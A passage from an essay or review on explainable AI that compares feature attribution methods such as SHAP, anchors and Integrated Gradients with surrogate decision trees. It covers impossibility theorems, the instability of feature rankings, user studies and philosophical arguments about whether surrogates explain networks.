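v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For the XOR network at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), this is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Each feature adds 1 by itself and the pair subtracts 2, which gives the formula x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. The formula is right on all four inputs, so in this case the repair restores everything in the tree. It also shows where the Shapley value of 0 came from. Bordt and von Luxburg's general result is

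φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/n) f₁…ₙ

where fᵢ is the separate effect of feature i and the other terms are the interactions that include it. For x1, this is 1 + ½ × (−2) = 0.

A complete list scores every nonempty set of features, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 scores for n features, or 255 for eight-input parity. With the average over all inputs as the baseline, 254 of these scores are 0 and the set of all eight features gets ½ or −½. Switching any feature reverses the sign of that score, so this one number determines the whole function. An index that only scores single features and pairs omits it. The standard Shapley interaction index gives every pair 1/14 or −1/14, which looks like many weak interactions, although the function has one strong interaction among all eight features.

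Most indices stop at some maximum size, and they differ in where they put the larger interactions. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley–Taylor index assigns them to the largest sets it allows, while Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values adjust the smaller sets to keep the total correct. According to *TT-FSI* (2026), the Faithful Shapley Interaction index uses the scores that make the best surrogate of the permitted size. That paper's method greatly reduces the memory needed to calculate the index, but the running time still at least doubles with each extra feature. Large interactions are also hard to estimate from samples. In tests with up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-feature interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-feature one.

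*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended interaction scores to texts of about 1,000 words. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", ordinary attribution gives "never" and "fails" separate positive scores. But hiding "never" makes the model classify the sentence as negative, so the effect of "fails" depends on "never". Other interaction indices were limited to about 20 features because they tried every combination, and a 100-word text has about 79 million sets of up to five words. SPEX assumes that only a few of these sets matter and chooses which words to hide in each run to find them. This takes about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 words.

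*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed only about a tenth as many runs. It hides random words, records the language model's outputs, fits gradient-boosted trees to the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Trees suit this job because large interactions in language models usually come with smaller ones among the same words, and a tree can find those first. Across four datasets, its explanations predicted the model's output on new patterns of hidden words about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit did. SHAP scores can do worse on this measure than always guessing the average output. *ProxySPEX* therefore went back to a tree surrogate to find interactions in a manageable number of runs, but each surrogate covers only a single text. The explanation also keeps about 200 terms, which is a lot for a person to read.

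### Anchors, or local rules with stated coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues' own remedy for unclear coverage is the anchor, a rule that is nearly sufficient for the model's answer. A rule's precision is how often inputs that satisfy it get the same answer as the original input, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. It tests each candidate on varied inputs until it can estimate the precision with high confidence. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those with at least 95% precision.

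Anchors restore conditions, thresholds and interactions, but only for part of the input space. For neural networks, an average anchor covered 16.6% of test cases in the loan data, 7.6% in the income data and 1.1% in the reoffending data. A well-chosen set covers much more. For a gradient-boosting model of reoffending, ten anchors covered about half of the cases, while an average anchor covered 4.8%. But as the set grows, it becomes a global rule set and has the same problem of size. The XOR network needs four anchors, one for each leaf of the tree. For parity, every anchor must mention all eight input variables and covers only one of the 256 possible inputs, so a full set has 256 rules.

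In a study with 26 students, anchors usually helped people predict a model's behaviour. When the model answered questions about a picture, students who had seen one LIME explanation were right in 57.5% of the predictions they made, slightly below the 61.5% with no explanation. After one anchor, they were right in 93.0%. They made predictions in only 31.9% of cases, compared with 71.5% after LIME, because they could tell when the anchor's rule didn't apply. LIME did about as well as anchors in some conditions. With two explanations on the income data, students were right in 89.9% of their predictions after LIME and 87.4% after anchors.

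Anchors are least useful close to a decision boundary. For a man whom the income model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of a possible twelve conditions, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative in such cases. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method has to divide continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that checking precision takes a lot of sampling. A strict guarantee would require proof instead of sampling. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that the number of checks needed to find a minimal sufficient set grows only linearly with the number of features. Each check can be slow for a network, though, as with global sufficient sets.

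### What attribution gains in return

Attribution methods compute their scores from the network itself, so they don't depend on a second model of its behaviour on all inputs. This matters most where a global surrogate is wrong. At (0.4, 0.4), the four-leaf tree gives a different answer from the XOR network, so it doesn't explain the network's decision. Integrated Gradients with baseline (0,0) gives each feature a score of 0.4, and the scores add up to the network's output of 0.8.

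Attribution also works when nobody has a readable surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that almost no readable rule-based system is suitable for text or images, because there are too many features. Most attribution methods fit a small model too, but they fit a new one for each input, and it can be useful for that input even if no simple model describes the whole network. A bank can therefore give a refused applicant a list of scores without first checking whether a faithful decision tree of reasonable size exists.

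## How much can be inferred about a network from its attributions?

A refused loan applicant who receives feature scores will probably use them to guess how the model would treat a slightly different application. If income has a large positive score, for instance, a higher income would seem to help. The XOR and parity networks showed that such guesses can be wrong, but both are deliberately awkward examples. Premise 4 requires such guesses to be fairly safe for ordinary networks. Several theorems limit what a user can conclude from the scores, and experiments have measured how well people predict a model's output after seeing the scores.

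### When scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the output either rises or falls when income goes up a little and everything else stays the same. The user sees only the scores and follows some rule for choosing an answer, which may include tossing a coin. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

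- **Specificity** is the probability of answering "rises" when the output does rise.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability of answering "falls" when the output does fall.

Both numbers are worst-case values, taken from the model of each kind on which the rule does worst. A user who ignores the scores and answers "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two numbers add up to 1 for any such guess, and would add up to 2 for a perfect rule.

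Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the total can't exceed 1 for any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model could be any of a fairly rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

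The proof works because the scores depend on the baseline, while the question is only about inputs near x. We can therefore change the model far from x until the scores come out as we like. Here are three models with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 1, where all three output 1:

| Model | Output from 0 to 0.8 | Output above 0.8 | Score at x = 1 | If x increases slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
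| A | x | x | 1 | output rises |
| B | 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | output falls |
| C | 2 − 1.5x | x | −1 | output rises |

With a single feature, completeness makes the score equal to f(1) − f(0). Models A and B have the same score, but increasing the feature moves their outputs in opposite directions. If a user who sees a score of 1 answers that the output falls with probability p, the answer is right for B with probability p and for A with probability 1 − p. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, so they sum to at most 1. Conversely, models A and C are identical near x but have opposite scores.

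Adding features that the networks don't use doesn't help distinguish A from B. Linearity and completeness give the one feature each network uses the same score as before and the others 0, so the full lists of scores for A and B still match. The example also doesn't require a deep network, because a ReLU network with one hidden layer of two units can compute any of the three models.

This result is more damaging for attribution than Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, because it concerns inputs close to x, while theirs concerns a neighbourhood that may extend far from x. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean a rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. That doesn't follow in general, as the XOR network's scores of 0 at (1,1) showed.

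### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a rich class. Scores may still usually be right for the models people train, or a user may know enough about a model to exclude cases like B. For example, if the user knows that the model is linear, the scores show which way the output moves.

The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients, because they aren't complete and don't use a baseline. In the table, the gradient at x = 1 is correct in all three cases, at 1 for A and C and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient can perfectly distinguish models that respond to a feature from models that don't, provided the change in the feature is small enough. Complete and linear methods still aren't guaranteed to do better than guessing at this task. But the change may have to be very small, since in the ten-layer tent network a gradient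 can be wrong for a change of a thousandth.

Scores can also be misleading outside the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple polynomials, including f(x) = ax² − x. If half of the baseline inputs are 0.8 and half are −0.8, the score at x = 1 is 0.36a − 1, while the slope there is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 31% of the time.

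To test trained networks, they used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test inputs per network. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to establish whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

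SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, possibly because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. On the images, every method was close to guessing. The image result may matter less in practice, because the questions concerned single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap. The tabular result is harder to dismiss, because a feature there can be something a loan applicant might change.

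Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method, which is to change the feature and run the network again. Suppose the output can't change by more than L times the change in the input, and we want to detect any effect of at least ε when a feature changes by up to δ. After n runs on randomly chosen values, the sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the specificity is 1. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs.

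TREPAN also queries the network repeatedly, and it stores the results in a tree that a person can consult later. But a tree with imperfect fidelity has no worst-case guarantee either. It can agree with the network on 95% of inputs and still be wrong everywhere in a small neighbourhood of one applicant. The theorem therefore shows that scores can't replace a perfect surrogate, but most surrogates fall far short of that standard.

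### Does an explanation narrow down the possible models?

The hypothesis test concerns one question at a time. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation tells us anything substantial about a model at all. They start with the set of functions that the model could be, given what we already know, including the model's output for the input x₀. They then keep only the functions that would produce the same explanation at x₀. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original.

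They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. We draw n random inputs, label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The average quality of this match is the set's Rademacher complexity:

R = average of [ max over f in the set of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ. A set that can fit any labels perfectly, with outputs between −1 and 1, has a complexity of 1. A set containing only one function has a complexity of 0.

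A linear model's output and gradient at one input determine the whole function, so the gradient is as informative as possible. If the model can have tiny, steep wiggles around a straight line, the gradient may describe only a wiggle and is no longer informative. An "explanation" that just repeats the model's output is never informative, even though it is perfectly faithful.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
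|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slopes are limited in size and in how fast they change |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | | a tree of any depth |
| Some input with a different answer | a tree of any depth | a tree up to a fixed depth |
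| The nearest input with a different answer | | a tree of any depth |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP uses outputs from all over the input space. But the Shapley values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. Randomly drawn inputs with continuous features almost never share one, so a deep enough tree can put each such input in its own tiny leaf, give it any label, and still produce the required scores. The result holds even for models that add up a separate curve for each feature, if the curves can be arbitrarily complicated. The scores for one input give only one point on each curve, and the curves could take any shape elsewhere.

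Exact anchors and nearest counterfactuals avoid the problem because they describe a whole region. If the nearest input with a different answer is at distance 2, every closer input has the same answer. Practical algorithms rarely provide such guarantees. Ribeiro and colleagues aim for anchors with 95% precision, and most counterfactual methods search for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest.

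The anchor result also shows how strict the definition is. A rule that correctly predicts the model's answer for 95% of the inputs it covers is useful to most people, but it is uninformative under this definition because the other 5% can contain any number of tiny exceptions. The same reasoning applies to a global tree with 95% fidelity. Yet the definition counts any reduction in complexity, however small, as informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the amount of information is a task for future work.

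Their positive results require a known limit on the model's complexity. Trained networks may well be simple enough, as Hanin and Rolnick's counts of linear regions suggest, but users seldom have a guaranteed limit. The condition for gradients is especially doubtful for deep networks, since Balduzzi and colleagues found that gradients at nearby inputs can become almost unrelated as layers are added. No ReLU network with a bend in it strictly meets the condition, because its slope jumps at the bend. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could instead state how far from an input its explanation stays roughly the same. They proved that a gradient reported with this distance is informative for any differentiable function with bounded slopes.

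Supporters of attribution often recommend it for models too complex for a surrogate. By this definition, attribution is informative only when the user can rule out very complex models. Attribution may still work when no small tree matches the model. A limit on depth could be 1,000 levels, and researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature that nobody could write as a short set of rules. Günther and colleagues nevertheless doubt that current local explanations are suitable for Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

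### Rankings that change after retraining

Users often reduce attributions to a ranking of features by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, list three properties that a ranking should have:

- **Faithful:** it puts features in the same order as their scores in the model.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when somebody retrains the model.
- **Complete:** it decides which feature comes first in every pair. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

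A ranking of features provably cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once if two training runs can produce models that score a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose one model relies more on income and another relies more on a closely correlated feature, such as savings. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. A ranking that does both is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

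Such reversals are common. On a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between gradient-boosting models. Among 20 small neural networks trained on the same data, 87% of all feature pairs changed order more than 10% of the time. When SHAP was recalculated 20 times for a single network, with different random background samples, only 11% of pairs changed order that often, so most of the changes came from differences between the networks. Correlation alone isn't enough to make the order unstable. In a set of real loan data, the correlated features clearly differed in importance, and none of those pairs was unstable.

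In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, 43% of refused applicants would get a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. The average is more stable, but it describes what models of this type tend to learn rather than the particular model that refused the applicant.

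They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and this exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions. The main theorem assumes only that pairs of models with opposite orders exist. Whether a particular kind of network produces such pairs depends on how it is trained. Their formulas for how unequal the scores become in gradient boosting need further assumptions, including that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. This was only roughly true in their own tests.

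This theorem gives surrogates no advantage over attributions, because retraining can change both. A tree fitted to one network may split on income, and a tree fitted to the retrained network may split on savings.

### How well people predict a model

The theorems apply to an ideal user who draws only valid conclusions. Real users may know more about the model than the theorems assume, or may misread the scores. Researchers test what people can infer by showing them explanations and asking them to predict the model's output. In a forward test, people predict the output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, they predict how a change to an input would affect the output, or look for a change that would alter it.

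Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with 32 students and collected over 2,100 answers. In the forward test, students first saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an explanation for the original input and predicted the output for an edited version. The models were neural networks for income data and film reviews. The table combines both tests, with 95% margins of error:

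| | Income data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Change with LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 points | +1.0 ± 9.6 points |
| Change with anchors | +5.0 ± 8.6 points | +1.7 ± 9.4 points |

Only LIME on the income data had a clear effect. Anchors may have done worse than in Ribeiro and colleagues' study because Hase and Bansal required students to answer for every input, which removes the advantage of narrow rules that are right when they apply. They also balanced the examples by whether the model was right, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the true answer. Their result doesn't show that scores are better than rules, because the margins of error for LIME and anchors overlap considerably. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped.

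Such small effects may be due to inaccurate attributions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated classifier, so the part of each input that determined the answer was known. The inputs were graphs of a quantity over time, chosen so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each person saw heatmaps that overlapped with the relevant part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they predicted the classifier's answer for 20 more graphs.

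People predicted less accurately with heatmaps that had 70% or 55% overlap than with fully correct ones. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier had used. A heatmap can thus show exactly where the relevant information is and still leave many people unable to work out what the model does with it.

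Rules don't always help people more than weights do. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify mushrooms and wines from six features. They built two global surrogates for each network, a decision tree with two or three levels and a linear model shown as a list of weights. They selected examples so that each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them. The 340 participants saw the tree, the weights or a mixture of both, and made some predictions with the explanation in view and others from memory.

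Whether the tree or the weights worked better depended on the data and on whether people could keep looking at the explanation. For mushrooms, people with the tree in view predicted the network correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people with the weights. Guessing would give 50%. When people worked from memory, accuracy with the tree fell to 63.9% for both datasets, from 78.7% for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. People who had learned the weights for wine reached 72.3% from memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did better for mushrooms because the relationships there are less linear and because the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves.

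The result of the counterfactual test was less expected, since a tree displays its thresholds. When people had to change the network's answer by altering one feature of a wine, they succeeded 26.8% of the time with the tree and 43.6% with the weights. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant. People with the tree made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past its thresholds. A small step over a threshold changes the tree's answer if it leads to a leaf with the other label, but the network's own boundary may be somewhere else. The wine tree was therefore not a reliable guide to changing the network's decision, even though it agreed with the network on 90% of ordinary examples.

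These accuracies may be higher than the general public would achieve, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment compares formats but doesn't show how much either one helped. The earlier comparisons they review disagree about whether rules or weights are better.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as test subjects. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict a network's output without using the explanation. Their accuracy is then weak evidence of how much the explanation would help a person.

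None of these experiments directly tests premise 4. Hase and Bansal compared local scores with local rules, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared two global surrogates. A direct test would give one group attributions for a set of individual predictions and another group a tree for the whole network. Both groups would have the same time to study them and would then make predictions on the same new inputs. The test would also need to use networks of different sizes, since a tree that people can read when there are six features may be too long or too inaccurate when there are sixty.

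## Is a surrogate an explanation of the network at all?

The move away from surrogates matters only if they explained networks, and some critics say they never did. In their view, a second model fitted to a network's outputs can't show why the network produces them, however closely its outputs match the network's. If they are right, researchers gave up little when they turned to attribution, and Premise 4 is easier to accept, provided the same criticism doesn't apply to attributions.

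### The rationalisation objection

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using black boxes, meaning models too complex to follow, for high-stakes decisions and should use simple models instead. One of her grounds, as Sullivan (2024) recounts in *SIDEs*, is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this kind of criticism the rationalisation objection, because it treats the second model as a plausible story made up after the event. He rejects the objection, but first puts it in what he considers its best form:

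- The simpler model calculates its answers differently from the network.
- It doesn't always give the same answers either.
- A model with both faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
- Therefore such models don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

The XOR network and its four-leaf tree illustrate the first complaint. The network adds its inputs, while the tree tests each one separately, so they disagree at (0.4, 0.4). Anyone who took the tree as a description of how the network works would be wrong.

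The second complaint is that wherever the surrogate and the network give different answers, the surrogate's reasons can't be the network's reasons. Fleisher thinks such disagreements are unavoidable in practice, since a readable model that always matched the network would be just as accurate and could replace it.

Fleisher accepts both complaints as clearly true, but they don't apply to every surrogate. Exact conversion produces trees that match their networks on every input, and DeepRED's intermediate rules for the parity network follow its successive XORs. These networks are very small, though. For a large network, a readable surrogate is usually a short tree fitted to the outputs, and both complaints apply to it. The dispute is about whether such a tree can still help anyone understand the network.

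### A faithful surrogate that left out race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether a high-fidelity surrogate could mislead people about a model. They used US court records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, with 37 features each and a label for whether the defendant had fled or committed another crime. Forty-seven law students first chose which features a model should and shouldn't use. They most wanted to exclude race and gender and to include previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

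Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that instead used race and gender and ignored the two features from the defendant's record. One of its rules labels a man who doesn't pay rent as risky if he is African American. They fitted three surrogates to this classifier. Forty-one of the students each saw either one surrogate or the classifier's own rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

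| What the students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail and court record | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every row, and the students knew that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Even so, most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model.

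A surrogate can leave out race and still have high fidelity because other features, such as postcode, can be correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can leave out a forbidden feature that the model uses. Suppose that x1 and x2 are equal for every person in the data, that x2 is forbidden, and that the model outputs yes when x2 is at least 0. A surrogate that outputs yes when x1 is at least 0 has a fidelity of 100% but doesn't use x2.

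The proof depends on measuring fidelity only on people who could occur in the data. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which is usually a weakness but would help here, because if x1 and x2 vary independently and are each as likely to be positive as negative, the surrogate and the model agree only half the time. To find out whether a network ignores a protected feature, an auditor therefore has to check fidelity on unnatural combinations of features as well as ordinary cases.

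The experiment doesn't show how often surrogates mislead people in practice. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their surrogates to mislead, and each group had only about ten people. The classifier was a set of rules rather than a neural network, so that students could judge it directly. In a follow-up, the six remaining students could ask for other explanations, such as one that separated defendants by race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model, which suggests people are harder to mislead when they can choose the questions.

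### False models that still help

Scientists often use models they know to be false, and several philosophers defend surrogates on this ground. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that nobody can give a true causal explanation, in the traditional sense, of a black box's decisions. He proposes that researchers aim instead for understanding, which can come from representations that are partly false. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel positions to make the system easier to follow, but it has to get the lines, stations and connections right.

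Páez concludes that approximate models, such as decision trees, are the best way to understand a black box as a whole. He also considers them necessary for understanding its individual decisions, because people need a picture of the whole model before they can reason about how a decision might have gone differently. Similarly, someone who knows only that greenhouse gases warm the planet can't work out how a huge volcanic eruption would affect temperatures, because that requires some knowledge of the climate as a system. Varying an input and watching the output, as LIME does, gives people too little to generalise from, so on this view attribution depends on surrogates and can't replace them.

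That conclusion is too strong. TREPAN's trees are also built only from the network's inputs and outputs, so they contain no more information about its internal steps than LIME's scores do. Their advantage is that they draw on many more inputs and show where each answer applies. People can also learn something from local scores without a global surrogate, as students did with LIME in Hase and Bansal's test on income data.

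Fleisher replies to the rationalisation objection with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules never interacted. They do, but a student who learns the law still understands gases better. Fleisher argues that deliberate falsehoods can help by making a model simple enough to grasp, by showing which factors make no real difference, and by removing real influences that would obscure the pattern of interest.

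Fleisher argues that LIME's linear models do all of these things. They are simple enough to calculate by hand, they give unimportant features a weight of zero, and they concentrate on small changes, which a loan applicant is more likely to be able to make than large ones. He also points to a test in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it. LIME's explanation showed that the classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow, even though the linear model was false as a description of the classifier's calculation.

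The comparison with gases is incomplete because physicists know when the ideal gas law fails, for instance at high pressure, while a user who knows only that a surrogate has 98% fidelity can't tell where the other 2% lies. Giving a feature no weight is also helpful only if the feature doesn't matter, and the bail surrogates gave race no weight even though it mattered. Páez himself says that approximate models must be "absolutely transparent about their limitations", and a single fidelity figure isn't enough to meet that requirement.

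Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree and that some are easy to manipulate, so successful uses may be rare now. He claims only that they are possible in principle. The wolf example is enough to support that claim, but it gives no reason to trust any particular surrogate.

### Surrogates as toy models

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), compares short trees and rule lists with the toy models used in science, which are extremely simple and highly idealised. Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, is one of his examples. But he finds that surrogates don't fit the usual justifications for idealisation.

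Scientists sometimes simplify a problem because it is too hard to calculate, and they expect to put the missing detail back later. Nobody plans to do this with a surrogate, because restoring all the detail would make it as hard to understand as the network. Scientists also simplify by keeping only the causes that make a difference to the outcome. That should leave one correct list of causes, but a network usually has many surrogates that are about equally accurate and use different features.

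Páez therefore justifies surrogates by their use. In his account, a person understands a network if they can use it successfully and work out what it would do in other circumstances. He thinks a toy surrogate should approximate the network reasonably well, and that researchers should test whether its intended users can understand it.

One of his examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest for predicting diabetes. Patients can see from the tree that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking could change their classification. People in a user study answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with this tree than with a rule list. This is evidence that people can read the tree, but they could still draw false conclusions about the forest even if they read the tree perfectly.

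A surrogate with high fidelity can therefore do poorly by Páez's own standard. The wine tree in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment usually agreed with its network but was a poor guide to how to change the network's answer.

His other two examples are simple models that researchers trained directly on data, so they could replace a black box rather than explain one. Jung and colleagues studied 165,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A checklist that used only age and previous failures to appear in court did about as well as random forests with 64 features. Where such a model exists, Rudin's advice to use it instead of the black box is hard to fault. The advice is less helpful for tasks such as image recognition and translation, where, as Fleisher notes, many developers believe deep networks are considerably more accurate.

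### When does a simplification become a deception?

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood in itself isn't the problem, but asks what separates a good simplification from a bad one. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution by the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification shifted blame for pollution from highways to farms, and it did not last.

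Her framework evaluates an explanation method in four stages:

1. What is the explanation for, and is that purpose appropriate?
2. What kind of idealisation does the method use, and what justifies it?
3. Which standards must the idealisation meet, and does it pass a test of them?
4. Do users understand the explanation's purpose and limits?

For the third stage, Sullivan assumes that the methods aim to distort only what makes no difference to the network's output. She suggests three rules for testing this. A *mapping* rule requires the simple model to match the network on every input. An *elimination* rule requires that removing any combination of the features marked as irrelevant leaves the output unchanged. A *probabilistic* rule requires only that one of these conditions hold often enough.

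Elimination can catch errors that fidelity misses. The surrogate that 88% of students trusted matches the classifier on 98.2% of cases, so it does well on a probabilistic version of the mapping rule. But it fails elimination because it treats race as irrelevant, while changing a defendant's race can change the classifier's answer.

Attributions can fail as well. For the XOR network at (1,1), with baseline (0,0), both Shapley values are 0, even though switching off either feature changes the output. The scores therefore fail elimination, and a reader could easily misread them as meaning that both features are irrelevant.

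Sullivan reaches a similar conclusion about LIME and SHAP in general. She cites a comparison in which the best method approached 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often scored lower. She suggests that even 80% agreement may be too low to show that an explanation has captured what causes the output. She knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but other researchers had hidden a model's most influential feature from both LIME and SHAP.

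People use counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse a decision, both to understand the decision and to learn how to get a better one. These uses can conflict. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant mainly because of race. A method that suggests only feasible changes might tell the applicant to pay off some debt, which may be good advice but hides the main reason for the refusal. The advice may also be unreliable, because most methods ignore how changing one feature affects others in the real world.

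The rationalisation objection is therefore no reason to prefer attributions to surrogates. Fleisher's main example of a method open to the objection is LIME, and most other attribution methods also amount to fitting a small linear model around one input. Such a model calculates differently from the network and gives different answers away from that input. A gradient is a partial exception because it correctly gives the network's slope at one point, but people usually want to draw broader conclusions from it. Rudin can consistently reject surrogates because she rejects explanations of black boxes in general, but someone who shared her grounds and still relied on LIME would be inconsistent.

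Sullivan's verdict is a qualitative judgement that depends on her assumption about what the methods aim for. Páez denies that toy surrogates are idealisations of that kind, so he could reject her third stage, but he would still have to answer her questions about purpose and users. As a remedy, Sullivan suggests combining several imperfect methods, much as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Somebody would then have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and too many explanations can confuse the people who receive them.

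### Testing an explanation against its rivals

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI models need similar statistical safeguards. It treats every explanation as a surrogate that has to answer a stated set of questions about the network. The error of an explanation e is

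L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the gap between the two answers. If the questions ask only for the network's output on ordinary inputs, and D is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, L(e) is 1 minus the fidelity.

When several explanations share the lowest possible error, the paper recommends reporting all of them or adding questions that can tell them apart. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, "x1 is at least 0" and "x2 is at least 0" both have an error of 0 on ordinary inputs, but questions about changing x1 or x2 separately rule out the first. The paper proves a similar result for a small model with two internal units, either of which is enough to switch on the output. With ordinary questions, an explanation that mentions only one unit is as good as one that mentions both. Adding questions about setting each unit separately rules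 out every explanation except the one with both.

The paper also proposes comparing each explanation with explanations of networks that have learned nothing, such as copies with random weights. Let T measure how well the explanation fits its network. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

so 20 random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's hidden values. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing on every layer of the language model BERT. On no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, so their success was not good evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

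For attributions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the features as T. This is a stricter test than the earlier randomisation tests, which check only whether a heatmap changes when the weights do. A user would also need to know how much the scores vary between background samples and between training runs.

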